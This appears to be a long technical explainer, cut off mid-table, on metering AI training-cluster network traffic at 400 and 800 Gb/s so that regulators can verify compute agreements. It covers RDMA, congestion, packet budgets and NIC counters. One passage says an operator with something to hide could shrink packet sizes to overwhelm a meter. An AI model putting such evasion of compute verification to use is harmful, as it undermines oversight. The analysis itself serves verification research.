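# Can AI Cluster Traffic Be Metered Inline at 400 and 800 Gigabits per Second?

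## What is inline metering of an AI fabric, and how fast must it work?

An AI fabric is the network that joins the accelerators in a training cluster. Accelerators are the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that do the arithmetic of training, and one large model can occupy thousands of them for months. Inline metering means placing a device in the path of the fabric's live traffic to count the traffic, sort it by kind, or hold some of it back. The device can be the network card already in each server, a switch, or extra equipment on the cable. Every packet must pass through the device, so a meter that cannot keep up slows the network. Equipment that works from a copy of the traffic does not slow the network, but it cannot hold traffic back.

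Cloud companies already record bandwidth use, along with chip-hours and power draw, for billing and fraud detection, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A newer idea is for a regulator or treaty partner to use such records or controls to check what a cluster is doing. Whether that is practical depends heavily on speed. Links in current clusters run at 400 or 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s), and at 400 Gb/s a full-size packet passes in 84 billionths of a second.

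### From one accelerator's memory to another's

In data parallelism, a common way to spread training over a cluster, several groups of accelerators each hold a complete copy of the model and work on different examples. At the end of every step, each group sends its gradients (one number per parameter, giving the direction and size of the suggested change) and gets back the average, so that every copy of the model is updated in the same way. This exchange, called an all-reduce, is a collective operation, which means all participants must take part before the work continues.

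*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the volume by multiplying the number of parameters by the bytes each gradient value takes up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) does the same calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the gradients total about 810 gigabytes, and each group of 128 NVIDIA H100 GPUs must send and receive that much in every step of roughly 6.2 seconds. The 2024 paper assumes that a central server does the averaging; the ring-shaped exchanges common in practice move more data per group. If the 128 GPUs share the load evenly, each one sends about 6.3 gigabytes per step.

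In ordinary networking, the operating system uses the server's main processor to copy that block and split it up. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), the network card does this work instead, reading and writing memory by itself. Huang, Cui and colleagues explain in *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale* (2026), an account of ByteDance's systems, that programs still set aside memory, register it with the card, submit each request and handle the notices that come back. Programs also create a queue pair at each end of the connection. Each pair consists of a send queue and a receive queue, which together form one endpoint, and the card keeps state for every pair.

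The transfer begins when software places an entry in the send queue specifying the operation, the memory at both ends and the size. The software then writes to a register on the card, called the doorbell, to signal that work is waiting. In the GPU-initiated version described in *SigmaTrace* (2026), GPU threads do both steps without the main processor. The card then reads the gradients from GPU memory over PCIe, the bus inside the server. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's communication library, reports that the library uses this direct route only when the card and the GPU are on the same PCIe switch. Otherwise, the data goes through the server's main memory.

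The card splits an operation too large for one packet into many, as *OpenRDMA* (2026) describes, and puts headers on each. Most modern deployments use version 2 of RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE). According to *RDMACell* (2026), this version wraps each RDMA packet in ordinary UDP/IP headers so that standard Ethernet equipment can carry it. Switches read the outer headers, pick an output port and forward the packet. The receiving card matches the packet to its queue pair, writes the payload straight into memory and returns acknowledgements. When the operation is complete, the sending card posts a completion entry, and the sender's software can then reuse the buffer.

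The operating systems of the two servers don't handle individual packets anywhere along this path. A conventional traffic monitor that hooks into the operating system would therefore miss the gradients entirely, so the meter has to go in a card, in a switch or on the wire between them. *Communication-Semantic-Aware RDMA Loss Recovery for QP-scalable Hyperscale AI Training* (2026) explains that the card caches queue-pair state in a small on-chip memory, and that when active queue pairs outgrow it, the card has to fetch their state from the server's main memory, which adds a large delay. Keeping separate totals for each queue pair would need more of this fast memory.

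A meter on the network card cannot measure traffic over NVLink, the NVIDIA interconnect that links GPUs in the same server and, in recent designs, the same rack. Groups of GPUs that split a single layer of a model between them usually use NVLink because they exchange data so often. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes tapping the chips' own connections as very difficult, because the links run at terabytes per second, NVLink is proprietary, and manufacturers package the memory together with the chip. It gives a speed of around 100 gigabytes per second (800 Gb/s) for the links between servers, which have more open specifications and parts that are easier to swap.

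Many servers also contain a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own general-purpose cores, memory and operating system. An operator can load metering software onto the DPU and keep that software out of reach of whoever rents the server. But the DPU typically handles storage and north-south traffic, which runs between the data centre and the outside. Gradients are east-west traffic, which runs between machines inside the data centre, and in NVIDIA's designs they travel through separate cards called SuperNICs. Software on a DPU cannot count packets that don't pass through it, unless the SuperNICs report to it.

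### Counting, classifying and gating

Metering jobs vary in difficulty. Counting means reading a few header fields and adding to stored totals, such as packets or bytes per port, per pair of addresses or per queue pair. In the Llama example, a byte counter on one sending card would rise by about 6.3 gigabytes per step, and a packet counter by about 1.5 million. The card has to find the right total, add to it and write it back, but it doesn't need to read the payload.

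Classifying traffic means identifying what kind it is, such as gradients or stored files, training or inference, or a declared or undeclared job. A classifier can use packet headers, the sizes and timing of many packets, or the packets' contents if they aren't encrypted. Classification can happen after a packet has been forwarded. A card can keep a short record of each packet, and another processor can use the records to classify the traffic a second or an hour later. The card still has to make the records as fast as packets arrive.

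Gating means throttling or blocking live traffic, so the decision must be made before the packet leaves. A standing rule, such as one that bars one address from ever sending to another, needs only a table lookup. If a rule depends on what kind of traffic it is, the device must either hold the packet until the classifier finishes or use a verdict on earlier packets in the same flow. Using an earlier verdict is much less demanding, but it lets the first part of a forbidden transfer through, which may or may not matter when the transfer is 6.3 gigabytes long and repeats every few seconds.

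### Who proposes network-level measures

In AI governance, interest in inline metering comes mainly from people working on verification, or how one party to an agreement could check that another is keeping to it. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, propose six largely independent layers of evidence, one of which is network taps. The taps would log a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and analysts would compare the log with what the operator had declared, to confirm the declared workloads and rule out large undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues say that the last part of that analysis, proving from the logs that a cluster ran only the declared code, is an unsolved problem.

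Scher and Thiergart aim only to show that a given data centre is not carrying out a large training run. Among network measures, they favour capping bandwidth between small groups of chips at a level too low for training but high enough for a finished model to answer users. They estimate that a group of 128 GPUs needs 131 gigabytes per second in each direction to exchange gradients when training Llama 3.1 405B, but only 85 kilobytes per second to take in text when running it, a factor of about 1.5 million before compression. They acknowledge that distributed-training methods that communicate less would narrow this gap. Even a crude byte counter might still provide some information when the difference is this large.

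Later surveys discuss these ideas alongside other hardware measures. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. They want regulators or auditors to be able to confirm which chips took part in a training run, and they list network switches among the devices whose measurements could help classify a workload. They also note that a network card or switch receives information only about the devices directly connected to it, which limits any meter of this sort. Working out the shape and size of a cluster therefore requires reports from many cards and some assurance that none are missing.

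*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include restrictions on bandwidth or delay, and four include verification by devices outside the chip, a category that includes power sensors as well as network equipment.

The engineering support is thinner. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and rated limits on chip-to-chip networking as speculative if built into the chip, but feasible in the near term if outside equipment imposes them on the size of a cluster. Ansari also notes that published work has not addressed the performance loss from a related design, which would place a separate security processor between an AI chip and everything it communicates with. That design covers more than the network card does, but the performance loss is also unaddressed for the card. These proposals are paper designs and estimates,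 and none includes a timed prototype of an inline meter on a 400 or 800 Gb/s link.

### The packet budget

A first estimate of the difficulty needs only division. Take a RoCE packet with a payload of 4,096 bytes, the largest that RDMA allows. In front of the payload come an Ethernet header of 14 bytes, an IP header of 20, a UDP header of 8 and an RDMA transport header of 12. Behind it come two checksums of 4 bytes each. Ethernet also requires 8 bytes of preamble and a gap equal to 12 bytes before the next packet. The additions total 82 bytes, so the packet occupies the wire for 4,178 bytes, or 33,424 bits. (The first packet of a write carries 16 bytes more, to give the destination address and length, and IP version 6 would add 20 to every packet.)

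At 400 Gb/s, a 33,424-bit packet takes 84 nanoseconds to transmit, so about 12 million such packets can pass each second. At 800 Gb/s, the packet takes 42 nanoseconds and the rate is about 24 million per second. These rates are for one direction, but links carry traffic both ways at full speed, so a meter that covers sending and receiving must handle twice as many packets.

The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes, but it takes up 84 bytes, or 672 bits, on the wire once the preamble and interframe gap are included. A 400 Gb/s link can carry 595 million of these frames per second, and an 800 Gb/s link can carry 1.19 billion. A RoCE acknowledgement is 66 bytes, so frames near the minimum size do occur on a training fabric, though a link full of them would be unusual.

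For software, instructions per packet matter more than time per packet. Suppose a small core on a network card runs at 1.5 GHz and, allowing for time spent waiting on memory, completes one instruction every two clock cycles. It then executes 0.75 instructions per nanosecond. The table shows the resulting instructions per packet for one core handling one direction of one link. The 1,024-byte row represents a network with a smaller packet limit.

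| Packet | Time at 400 Gb/s | Packets per second | Instructions | Time at 800 Gb/s | Packets per second | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096-byte payload | 84 ns | 12 million | 63 | 42 ns | 24 million | 31 |
| 1,024-byte payload | 22 ns | 45 million | 17 | 11 ns | 90 million | 8 |
| 64-byte frame | 1.7 ns | 595 million | 1.3 | 0.84 ns | 1.19 billion | 0.6 |

With sixty-three instructions, a tight routine could read the header, find the right total in nearby memory and add to it. But a single trip to ordinary off-chip memory takes on the order of 100 nanoseconds, so a core that waits for one such trip per packet exceeds the 84 nanoseconds available. This one core also can't read the payload. The 4,096 bytes make 512 eight-byte words, and even one instruction per word would be eight times the instruction budget at 400 Gb/s and sixteen times at 800.

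### What parallel hardware changes

These numbers are for a single core, but real devices do many things in parallel. If sixteen cores take packets in turn, each has sixteen times as long per packet, or about 1.3 microseconds and 1,000 instructions at 400 Gb/s. The device keeps up with the link, but a packet that has to wait for its core to finish spends longer inside the device. A device can therefore meet its throughput target while doing badly on delay.

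Extra cores help only to the extent that the work can be divided among them. If sixteen cores all add to one shared total, they slow each other down. Usually, each core instead keeps a partial total and a slower process adds them up later. This works for counting but less well for strictly limiting a flow's rate, because each decision then needs an up-to-date total. The need to keep packets in order also limits how the work can be divided. *RDMACell* notes that RDMA's reliable mode guarantees in-order delivery. The simplest way for inline software to preserve that order is to send every packet of a queue pair to the same core. A large gradient transfer may use very few queue pairs. *Demystifying NCCL* gives a default of two logical channels per remote GPU and network card. Most of the sixteen cores could then be idle while one or two had to work within something close to the single-core budget.

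Fixed hardware instead uses a match-action pipeline, a row of circuit stages that each compare header fields with entries in a table and apply an action, such as adding one to a counter. The stages work on different packets at the same time, so a pipeline that accepts one packet on every tick of a 1 GHz clock handles a billion packets per second however many stages it has. That is about forty times the full-size packet rate at 800 Gb/s and enough for minimum-size frames at 400 Gb/s, but less than the 1.19 billion minimum-size frames per second that an 800 Gb/s link could deliver. Each stage can do only what its circuits provide for within one tick, so the pipeline cannot handle jobs that need loops, long memory or a look at the whole payload.

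### Why packet size matters as much as link speed

Going from 400 to 800 Gb/s doubles the packet rate, while going from full-size packets to minimum-size frames multiplies it by fifty. To work at line rate, the full speed of a link, a device must therefore keep up in both bits per second and packets per second. A device that keeps up with large packets can still fall behind on small ones.

Huang and colleagues measured this effect at lower speeds. On a 100 Gb/s link with 4,096-byte packets, both of the RDMA modes they tested ran close to full speed. With 1,024-byte packets, the reliable mode still reached 92 Gb/s, but the datagram mode, in which every packet is its own message, fell to 48 Gb/s. On a 200 Gb/s link with 4,096-byte packets, the reliable mode reached 191 Gb/s and the datagram mode 115 Gb/s. They conclude that packet-processing rate can become the limit as links get faster. However,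 the datagram mode's two slow results work out to about 5.9 million and 3.5 million packets per second, which doesn't suggest a single fixed packet-rate limit. Something else must also have mattered, perhaps a difference in hardware or in how software handed over each message.

Gradient traffic is easier to meter in this respect than other workloads, because a transfer of several gigabytes consists almost entirely of full packets. In the ByteDance recommendation-training system that Huang and colleagues describe, the average message is only 20 kilobytes, or about five packets. The operator also controls packet size. An operator who wanted to overwhelm a meter could lower the limit from 4,096 to 1,024 bytes. This would nearly quadruple the packet rate but reduce goodput (the rate at which useful data arrives) only from 98% to 93% of the link's speed, provided the network cards kept up. A meter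 can be sized for large packets if the operator is cooperative, but it needs a good deal of headroom, or a rule about packet size, if the operator has something to hide.

### Link speeds in 2026

In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart took 400 Gb/s as the standard high-speed setting for a connection between groups of chips. The newest equipment is faster. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a trade-press report of a company talk, describes a DPU with 800 Gb/s Ethernet, 64 Arm cores at 1.7 GHz and 275 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The DPU is part of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, where each compute tray has four links of 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) for its GPUs' traffic to other servers and another 800 Gb/s to the DPU. These are NVIDIA's specifications for one platform and are limited evidence of the mix of speeds across existing data centres, where older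 and slower links remain in use.

At 1.6 Tb/s, a full-size packet lasts 21 nanoseconds, which gives the 1.5 GHz core time for 16 instructions. If the link consists of two 800 Gb/s ports, each port still has 42 nanoseconds per packet, and the server needs twice as many meters. Bringing all the traffic to one place is harder, because a tray's four GPU links together carry up to 6.4 Tb/s each way, or 800 gigabytes and about 190 million full-size packets per second. That is nearly three times the rate at which the DPU's memory can take in data, so the DPU could not store and inspect the gradients even if all 64 cores did nothing else.

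NVIDIA nevertheless claims that its Astra arrangement lets the DPU control the data path for the whole tray and collect telemetry at line rate. ServeTheHome's reporter understood this to work through management links from the DPU to the other network cards, so that NVIDIA does not need a DPU on every GPU link. If so, the network cards do the counting and the DPU collects the results, which is consistent with the arithmetic. The claim comes from a product presentation, and ServeTheHome's account gives no packet rate.

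## Why can a small disturbance on the fabric slow a whole training job?

An inline meter can pass every throughput test and still slow a training job if it occasionally delays, drops or reorders packets. Each fault may last only microseconds, but it can delay the job for much longer, partly because of how RoCE reacts to congestion and loss, and partly because thousands of GPUs wait for the same exchange to finish.

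### Congestion

Congestion begins when packets reach a switch port faster than it can forward them. A common cause is incast, in which several machines send to one receiver at once. If seven cards on 400 Gb/s links all send at full speed to an eighth, the queue at the last switch grows by 300 kilobytes every microsecond, and a buffer of 30 megabytes fills in a tenth of a millisecond. RDMA was first used on networks that almost never lose packets, so operators of RoCE fabrics typically turn on priority flow control (PFC), which stops senders before the buffer overflows.

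When packets from one link fill a switch's buffer past a threshold, PFC makes the switch send a pause frame back along that link. The neighbour at the other end then stops sending all traffic of that priority class, including packets bound for idle destinations. Its own buffers begin to fill, it pauses the neighbours behind it, and the pauses can spread back to cards that had no part in the original congestion. *Validating and Tuning High-Throughput Ethernet Fabrics for AI and HPC*, a set of slides by Bortok and Sheth from the test-equipment maker Keysight, lists head-of-line blocking (packets stuck behind others bound elsewhere), spreading congestion and occasional deadlocks among PFC's problems. The slides also compare two runs of a 32-way exchange. One reached 95% of the ideal speed with 96 pause frames and about 17,000 congestion marks, and the other reached 87% with 546 pause frames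 and about 312,000 marks. Neither run had any retransmissions, so a fabric can slow noticeably even when no packets are dropped.

To keep pauses rare, many operators add DCQCN (Data Center Quantized Congestion Notification), which slows the flows that cause the queue. Once a queue passes a threshold lower than the one that triggers a pause, the switch marks the IP headers of some of its packets. The receiving card responds to marked packets by sending a congestion notification packet to the source. The sending card then cuts its rate for that queue pair by up to half, depending on how steadily notifications have been arriving, and raises the rate again in steps when they stop. The sending card can't react until a mark has reached the receiver and a notification has come back, so PFC still has to prevent packet loss in the meantime.

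Even together, the two mechanisms can let congestion slow unrelated traffic. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes networks at OpenAI and Microsoft. In one test, a seven-to-one incast ran over 400 Gb/s links alongside an unrelated connection to an idle machine in the same rack. With PFC alone, the unrelated connection fell to little more than the speed of the congested flows. With DCQCN and one queue pair per flow, it lost about 25%. With eight queue pairs, the average loss was smaller, but in some one-second intervals the connection ran at 100 Gb/s, a quarter of full speed. The paper calls DCQCN very hard to configure because the right settings depend on the traffic pattern. It cites Meta's 2024 paper on its training network as evidence that some large operators have turned DCQCN off.

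A slow inline meter could set off the same chain of events. Once its buffer is full, it must either pause the device upstream or drop packets, and a pause affects traffic that never passes through the meter. Even a meter that always keeps up slightly increases the buffer space PFC needs, because packets keep arriving after a switch sends a pause, and the meter's delay means the flow takes longer to stop. An extra 100 nanoseconds in each direction at 400 Gb/s requires only another 10 kilobytes per link.

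### Loss, reordering and timeouts

RoCE's original method for recovering lost packets is go-back-N, in which the receiving card accepts packets only in sequence. If packet 500 goes missing, the card discards packet 501 and everything after it, and sends back a negative acknowledgement. The sender then starts again from 500. One lost packet therefore wastes everything sent during a round trip, which is about 180 full-size packets on a 400 Gb/s link with a 15-microsecond round trip. Resending takes about 15% of the link's capacity if the network loses one packet in 1,000, and nearly two-thirds if it loses one in 100.

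With selective retransmission, the receiver keeps the later packets and the sender resends only the missing one. In *Falcon*, a Google paper on a competing transport, Singhvi, Dukkipati and colleagues (2025) tested selective retransmission and go-back-N on NVIDIA cards set to 200 Gb/s while a switch randomly dropped up to 1% of packets. RoCE's goodput fell by a factor of up to 3.4. The cards' selective method outperformed go-back-N by 5% to 95% for writes and read responses, but made no difference for other operations because the cards do not use it for them. Training benefits from the selective method because NVIDIA's collective library relies mainly on RDMA writes, according to *Congestion Control for Spraying with Congested Paths* (2025).

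Singhvi and colleagues also had the switch reorder packets without dropping any. RoCE's goodput was up to 20 times lower than Falcon's with go-back-N, and 5% to 52% lower with the selective method. When a packet arrives early, a RoCE receiver tends to treat it as a sign that an earlier one is lost. A meter that spreads packets across several cores and sends them out in a different order could therefore do more damage than one that occasionally drops a packet. Google built Falcon to replace RoCE in its own data centres, so it had reason to look for RoCE's weak points, but the result follows directly from the in-order rule.

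The receiver sends a negative acknowledgement only when a later packet exposes a gap. If the network loses the last packet of a transfer, no later packet follows, and the sender does nothing until a timer expires. RoCE takes this timer from the older InfiniBand standard, which defines it as 4.096 microseconds times two to the power of the setting. A setting of 14 gives 67 milliseconds, and 18 gives 1.07 seconds. Operators cannot make the timer very short, because the sender would then resend packets that were only late. At the 67-millisecond setting, losing a packet that takes 84 nanoseconds to send can delay a transfer for about 800,000 times as long.

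### How one slow link becomes everyone's delay

In a ring all-reduce among N GPUs, each GPU cuts its gradients into N pieces. At every stage, each GPU sends one piece to the next GPU in the ring and receives one from the GPU before it. After N−1 stages, each GPU holds one piece summed across all N GPUs, and another N−1 stages pass the summed pieces around the ring. A GPU cannot pass on a piece that has not arrived, so one slow link delays the next GPU, which delays the one after it, until the whole ring moves at the speed of the slow link.

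The delay can then spread further. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens in a job that uses pipeline parallelism, which splits the model's layers among groups of GPUs. One slow GPU delays its group, the delay leaves a gap in the work of that whole copy of the model, and the other copies then wait for its gradients.

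GPUs can hide some of this by computing while the network cards transfer data. A simple model of the time per step is

step time = computation + max(0, communication − overlap)

where overlap is the amount of communication that can run underneath the computation. If communication takes less time than the available overlap, the job has slack, and a small delay costs nothing. Once the slack is gone, every further millisecond of communication adds a millisecond to the step.

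In the Llama 3.1 405B example, suppose the job has 128 groups of 128 GPUs and each step takes 6.2 seconds. Each GPU exchanges its 6.3-gigabyte share of the gradients with its counterparts in the other 127 groups. The exchange uses a ring with 254 stages and moves about 12.6 gigabytes per GPU, which takes 0.25 seconds at 400 Gb/s.

If a meter slows one link by 2%, the exchange takes about 5 milliseconds longer. The step grows by 0.08% if none of that time is hidden, and doesn't grow if the job has 5 milliseconds of slack. A job that communicates more can lose more time. Suppose communication takes 3 of the 6.2 seconds, with 2 of the 3 hidden, and all of it has to keep pace with the slow link. The step then takes 61 milliseconds longer, or 1%, which is equivalent to losing the output of about 160 of the example's 16,384 GPUs.

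A fixed delay matters less. If the meter adds 100 nanoseconds to each of the 254 stages, the all-reduce takes 25 microseconds longer, or 0.0004% of the step. If software split the gradients into 100 separate all-reduces and ran them one after another, the added delay would be 2.5 milliseconds, or 0.04%. The delay matters more for very small messages, because latency makes up nearly all of their transfer time. Araujo and colleagues measured about 5.1 microseconds one way for a two-byte message between nearby 800 Gb/s cards, so 100 nanoseconds would add 2%. A job's step time would rise by that much only if the job consisted largely of tiny exchanges that didn't overlap with other work.

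Rare stalls are harder to dismiss. If each of n links independently has a probability p of stalling during a step, the chance that at least one stalls is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In the table, p is one in a million and the step is still 6.2 seconds.

| Links in use | Chance that a step is hit | Average time between affected steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0002% | 36 days |
| 64 | 0.0064% | 27 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.7 hours |
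| 100,000 | 9.5% | 65 seconds |

With 100,000 links, stalls of 67 milliseconds lengthen the average step by about 6 milliseconds, or 0.1%, and stalls of 1.07 seconds lengthen it by 1.6%. Laboratory results call for caution because, by the table's figures, an engineer testing a meter on two ports would wait more than a month, on average, for a fault that would occur about once a minute in a very large cluster.

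### How late can the sender's reaction be?

Metering software may have to share a network card's small processors with the code that adjusts sending rates. When it does, packets keep moving, but the sender responds late to congestion. *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (2022), which describes an early attempt to run a learned controller on the card, attributes packet loss to controllers that react too slowly, so that flows keep sending too fast and fill the queues.

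In *PCM*, a paper on programmable congestion control, Khalilov, Schneider and colleagues (2026) simulated how much delay a congestion control algorithm can tolerate between runs. Eight senders each sent 3 megabytes to one receiver over 100 Gb/s links, starting 25 microseconds apart. The senders used Swift, which sets the amount of data in flight from measured round-trip times. After each run of Swift, the simulator made the flow wait before the next run, while packets kept moving and feedback piled up. The median fairness score, where 1 means equal shares, stayed at 0.99 or higher for delays of up to about 36 microseconds. At 291 microseconds the score was 0.82, and the slowest flow took 1.11 times as long as with the shortest delay. At 582 microseconds the score was 0.78, and the slowest flow took 1.32 times as long as with the shortest delay.

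A hardware test by Singhvi and colleagues points to a similar limit. They slowed the software part of Falcon's congestion control during an incast at 200 Gb/s, with two hosts opening up to 100 connections each. The delay across the fabric rose only when they slowed it by more than 32 microseconds, and then by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The Falcon paper reports this as a rise in network delay, which does not lengthen every transfer in proportion, though Khalilov and colleagues cite it as a rise in completion time.

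Khalilov and colleagues also ran Swift on a real NVIDIA card, with three senders sharing one 100 Gb/s receiving port. Heavy diagnostic logging delayed the algorithm so much that it typically handled 42 acknowledgements at a time with three senders active, and more than 100 with one. The senders still settled into nearly equal shares. This is encouraging, but both the test and the simulated incast were small. Neither paper tested the delays on a full training job at 400 or 800 Gb/s. At 800 Gb/s, nearly 900 full-size packets pass in 36 microseconds, compared with 111 in the simulation, so queues could grow much further before the sender reacted.

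These results do not justify holding each packet in a meter for 36 microseconds. In the 254-stage ring, that delay would add 9 milliseconds to every all-reduce. It would also keep another 1.8 megabytes of data in flight on each 400 Gb/s link, and the sender's window and the meter's memory would both need room for it.

### What operators have recorded

In production, slow components do hold up training, although the network is often not the cause. Lin and colleagues studied 3,079 ByteDance jobs from January to May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. They used recorded timings to simulate how fast each job would have run if equivalent operations had all taken the same time. They found that 42.5% of the jobs were at least 10% slower than this ideal, and that stragglers, the workers that lag behind the rest, wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours.

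Most of the waste came from computation, for example when layers or long and short texts were divided unevenly among workers. Communication contributed little, and the exchange of gradients between copies of the model contributed least, because much of it overlapped with computation. But ByteDance had given the cluster ample bandwidth and tuned it to avoid congestion. The study shows that a well-provisioned fabric can have slack for a meter to use up, but a cluster with less bandwidth may have none. Jobs slowed mainly by a few faulty workers were rare, but their slowdown averaged a factor of 3.04, compared with 1.28 for all straggling jobs.

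*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites figures from earlier research that look worse. In that research, 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had components that kept working but slowed down, delaying completion by 34.59% on average. Operators of the 504-GPU cluster repeatedly removed servers that had become slow, but they had no record of speed at each step and noticed the problem only by comparing whole sessions. A 2% slowdown from a meter could go unnoticed for a long time in a cluster like that.

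Outright failures are easier to count but harder to trace to a cause. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on tracing faults in collective operations, cites Meta's figure of 419 interruptions from all causes in 54 days of training Llama 3, or about one every three hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) uses statistics from an earlier study, Unicron, and classes 20.1% of job terminations as network-related. Half of these are timeouts in NVIDIA's communication library, which a stalled GPU can trigger as easily as a bad cable. Link flapping, where a link repeatedly drops and comes back, accounts for 3.9%.

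Araujo and colleagues give the clearest example of a small network fault that slowed a whole job. During an OpenAI training run on 50,000 GPUs, an optical transceiver on one switch glitched and its four links flapped for about a minute. Three of those links served machines in the job, out of about 200,000 if every GPU had its own four-port card. The job's throughput fell by about 25% for that minute and then recovered fully. The job ran on MRC, a newer transport meant to survive such faults. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), a company paper on another such design, simulates ten flaps a minute on a 64,000-node network but treats that rate as very high and uncommon in practice.

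A slow link can delay training more than a failed one. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) models Llama 3.1 70B training on 96 GPUs, with a fault placed on each link in turn. Cutting a link's bandwidth by 75% could lengthen training more than removing the link, because the simulated routing avoided dead links but kept sending traffic over slow ones. A meter that can't keep up with traffic would also leave its link up but slow.

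### Do newer transports leave more room for a meter?

Engineers have spent several years making training networks less fragile. An Alibaba design from 2024, which Araujo and colleagues mention as earlier work, connected servers to pairs of first-tier switches and reached 15,000 GPUs with two tiers. More recent efforts change the transport itself. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension of RoCE by engineers from AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. RoCE normally keeps each queue pair on one path. An MRC sender uses packet spraying, sending successive packets of one queue pair over many paths. Each packet carries its own memory address, so the receiving card can store packets in whatever order they arrive.

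MRC turns PFC off, so switches will sometimes drop packets. The receiver reports which packets have arrived, and the sender resends only the others. A congested switch can also trim a packet, cutting off the payload and forwarding the header at high priority, so that the receiver can request the data again without waiting for a timer. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025), an overview by the specification's authors, describes a separate new transport designed for hardware acceleration. According to Araujo and colleagues, this transport shares MRC's packet spraying, trimming and selective retransmission but replaces RoCE instead of extending it.

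Araujo and colleagues compared MRC with RoCE on 64 GPUs with 400 Gb/s cards. A small program running inline on every card, roughly where a meter would sit, dropped incoming packets at random. In a ring all-reduce with 0.1% loss, RoCE performed poorly, while MRC was barely affected when messages were large. At 1% loss, RoCE was close to unusable and MRC delivered about a third of the intended throughput. RoCE performed much better in an all-to-all exchange, where every GPU sends to many others. With large messages and 0.1% loss, it hardly slowed, because other queue pairs kept the link busy while one recovered. MRC's developers ran the comparison and used each transport's preferred network layout, so the layout may explain some of the difference.

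Tolerance of reordering could help a meter more than tolerance of loss. With MRC, inline software could spread each queue pair's packets over all its cores instead of keeping them on one. No core could fall too far behind, because the receiver limits how many packets may be outstanding. This would remove the worst bottleneck for software that handles a few very large transfers.

MRC tolerates other disturbances less well. When a packet disappears without being trimmed, the sender treats the path as failed and stops using it until test packets get through. A meter between a card's port and its first switch is on every path through that port, so its random drops would make the sender stop using one healthy path after another. MRC's senders also divide traffic equally among the card's ports. Araujo and colleagues warn that the most congested set of links then limits the rest. This implies that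 a meter slowing one port by 2% could slow the entire card by 2%.

Variable delay may also cause trouble, because the congestion control recommended for MRC treats extra round-trip time as a sign of queues. A meter that took 100 nanoseconds for most packets and 20 microseconds for a few could make senders slow down on an empty network. Under MRC, the receiving machine can optionally report its own processing time for the sender to subtract, but that figure would not include delay from a separate meter on the cable. *Congestion Control for Spraying with Congested Paths* models sprayed traffic sharing a fabric with traffic that stays on single paths, as some storage traffic must. Congestion on a few paths can lead a spraying sender to cut its rate too far and leave much of the network unused, and a meter that slowed a few paths might have a similar effect.

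For now, a general-purpose meter has to satisfy the older, stricter rules of ordinary RoCE. Sohan and colleagues describe ordinary RoCE as the dominant open standard in production AI clusters, and an MRC card cannot use MRC to talk to a card that has only RoCE.

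## Can hardware counters count RDMA traffic without slowing it?

Of the three metering jobs, counting puts the least strain on the fabric because no packet has to wait for the result. Network cards already keep totals for each port while running at full speed. Keeping totals for each flow or queue pair usually requires an extra table lookup per packet, which could slow the card. Tests on 100 Gb/s ports suggest that lookups keep up easily with full-size packets but not always with the smallest ones. No published test appears to compare RDMA traffic at 400 or 800 Gb/s with such counters on and off.

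### From packet header to running total

NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, which preceded BlueField-4, has a match-action pipeline called the eSwitch (embedded switch) between its ports and the server. *XenoFlow* (Schrötter, Heimbrodt and Schnor, 2025) uses the eSwitch to distribute incoming requests between two servers, and its program shows how counting works.

When a packet arrives, a parser finds where each header begins and extracts the fields the program needs, which for *XenoFlow* is the IP source address. The pipeline compares that address with a table of two entries, one for even addresses and one for odd. The matching entry makes the hardware rewrite the packet's destination, choose an output port, add one to a packet counter and add the packet's length to a byte counter. Software reads both counters later. On a training cluster, an entry could instead match one neighbour's address and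 one queue pair number.

NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation* describes the same kind of pipeline and adds that packets matching no entry can go to the DPU's Arm cores and then return to the hardware. Schrötter and colleagues initially got only about 100,000 packets per second, or 1 Gb/s, because a missing setting in a software switch sent the traffic through an Arm core. An inline meter should avoid this path, so its table needs a final entry that forwards all other packets in hardware.

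### Ports, priorities, flows and queue pairs

The simplest counters cover a whole port. DPDK's *NVIDIA MLX5 Ethernet Driver*, a guide to using NVIDIA cards with an open-source packet-processing toolkit, distinguishes the port's totals from the driver's basic statistics. The basic statistics include only packets that the driver's software sent or received, so they would miss gradients sent over RDMA.

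Linux kernel documentation also describes counters for each priority on each port. Operators usually give RoCE its own priority, because PFC pauses one priority at a time. The byte total for that priority is then close to the total for RDMA, and the card needs no table entries to produce it. Virtual machines cannot read the physical port counters, so a cloud customer would have to get the figures from the operator.

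A flow counter belongs to a rule in the match-action table and counts the packets that match that rule. DPDK lists the RDMA transport header among the headers that rules can match, though a given card may support only some of the header's fields. The accompanying table shows the main fields in a RoCE packet that could be useful for counting.

| Header | Field | Size | Use in counting |
|---|---|---|---|
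| IP | Source and destination addresses | 32 bits each (128 in version 6) | Identify the two cards |
| IP | Congestion mark | 2 bits | Shows which packets met a queue |
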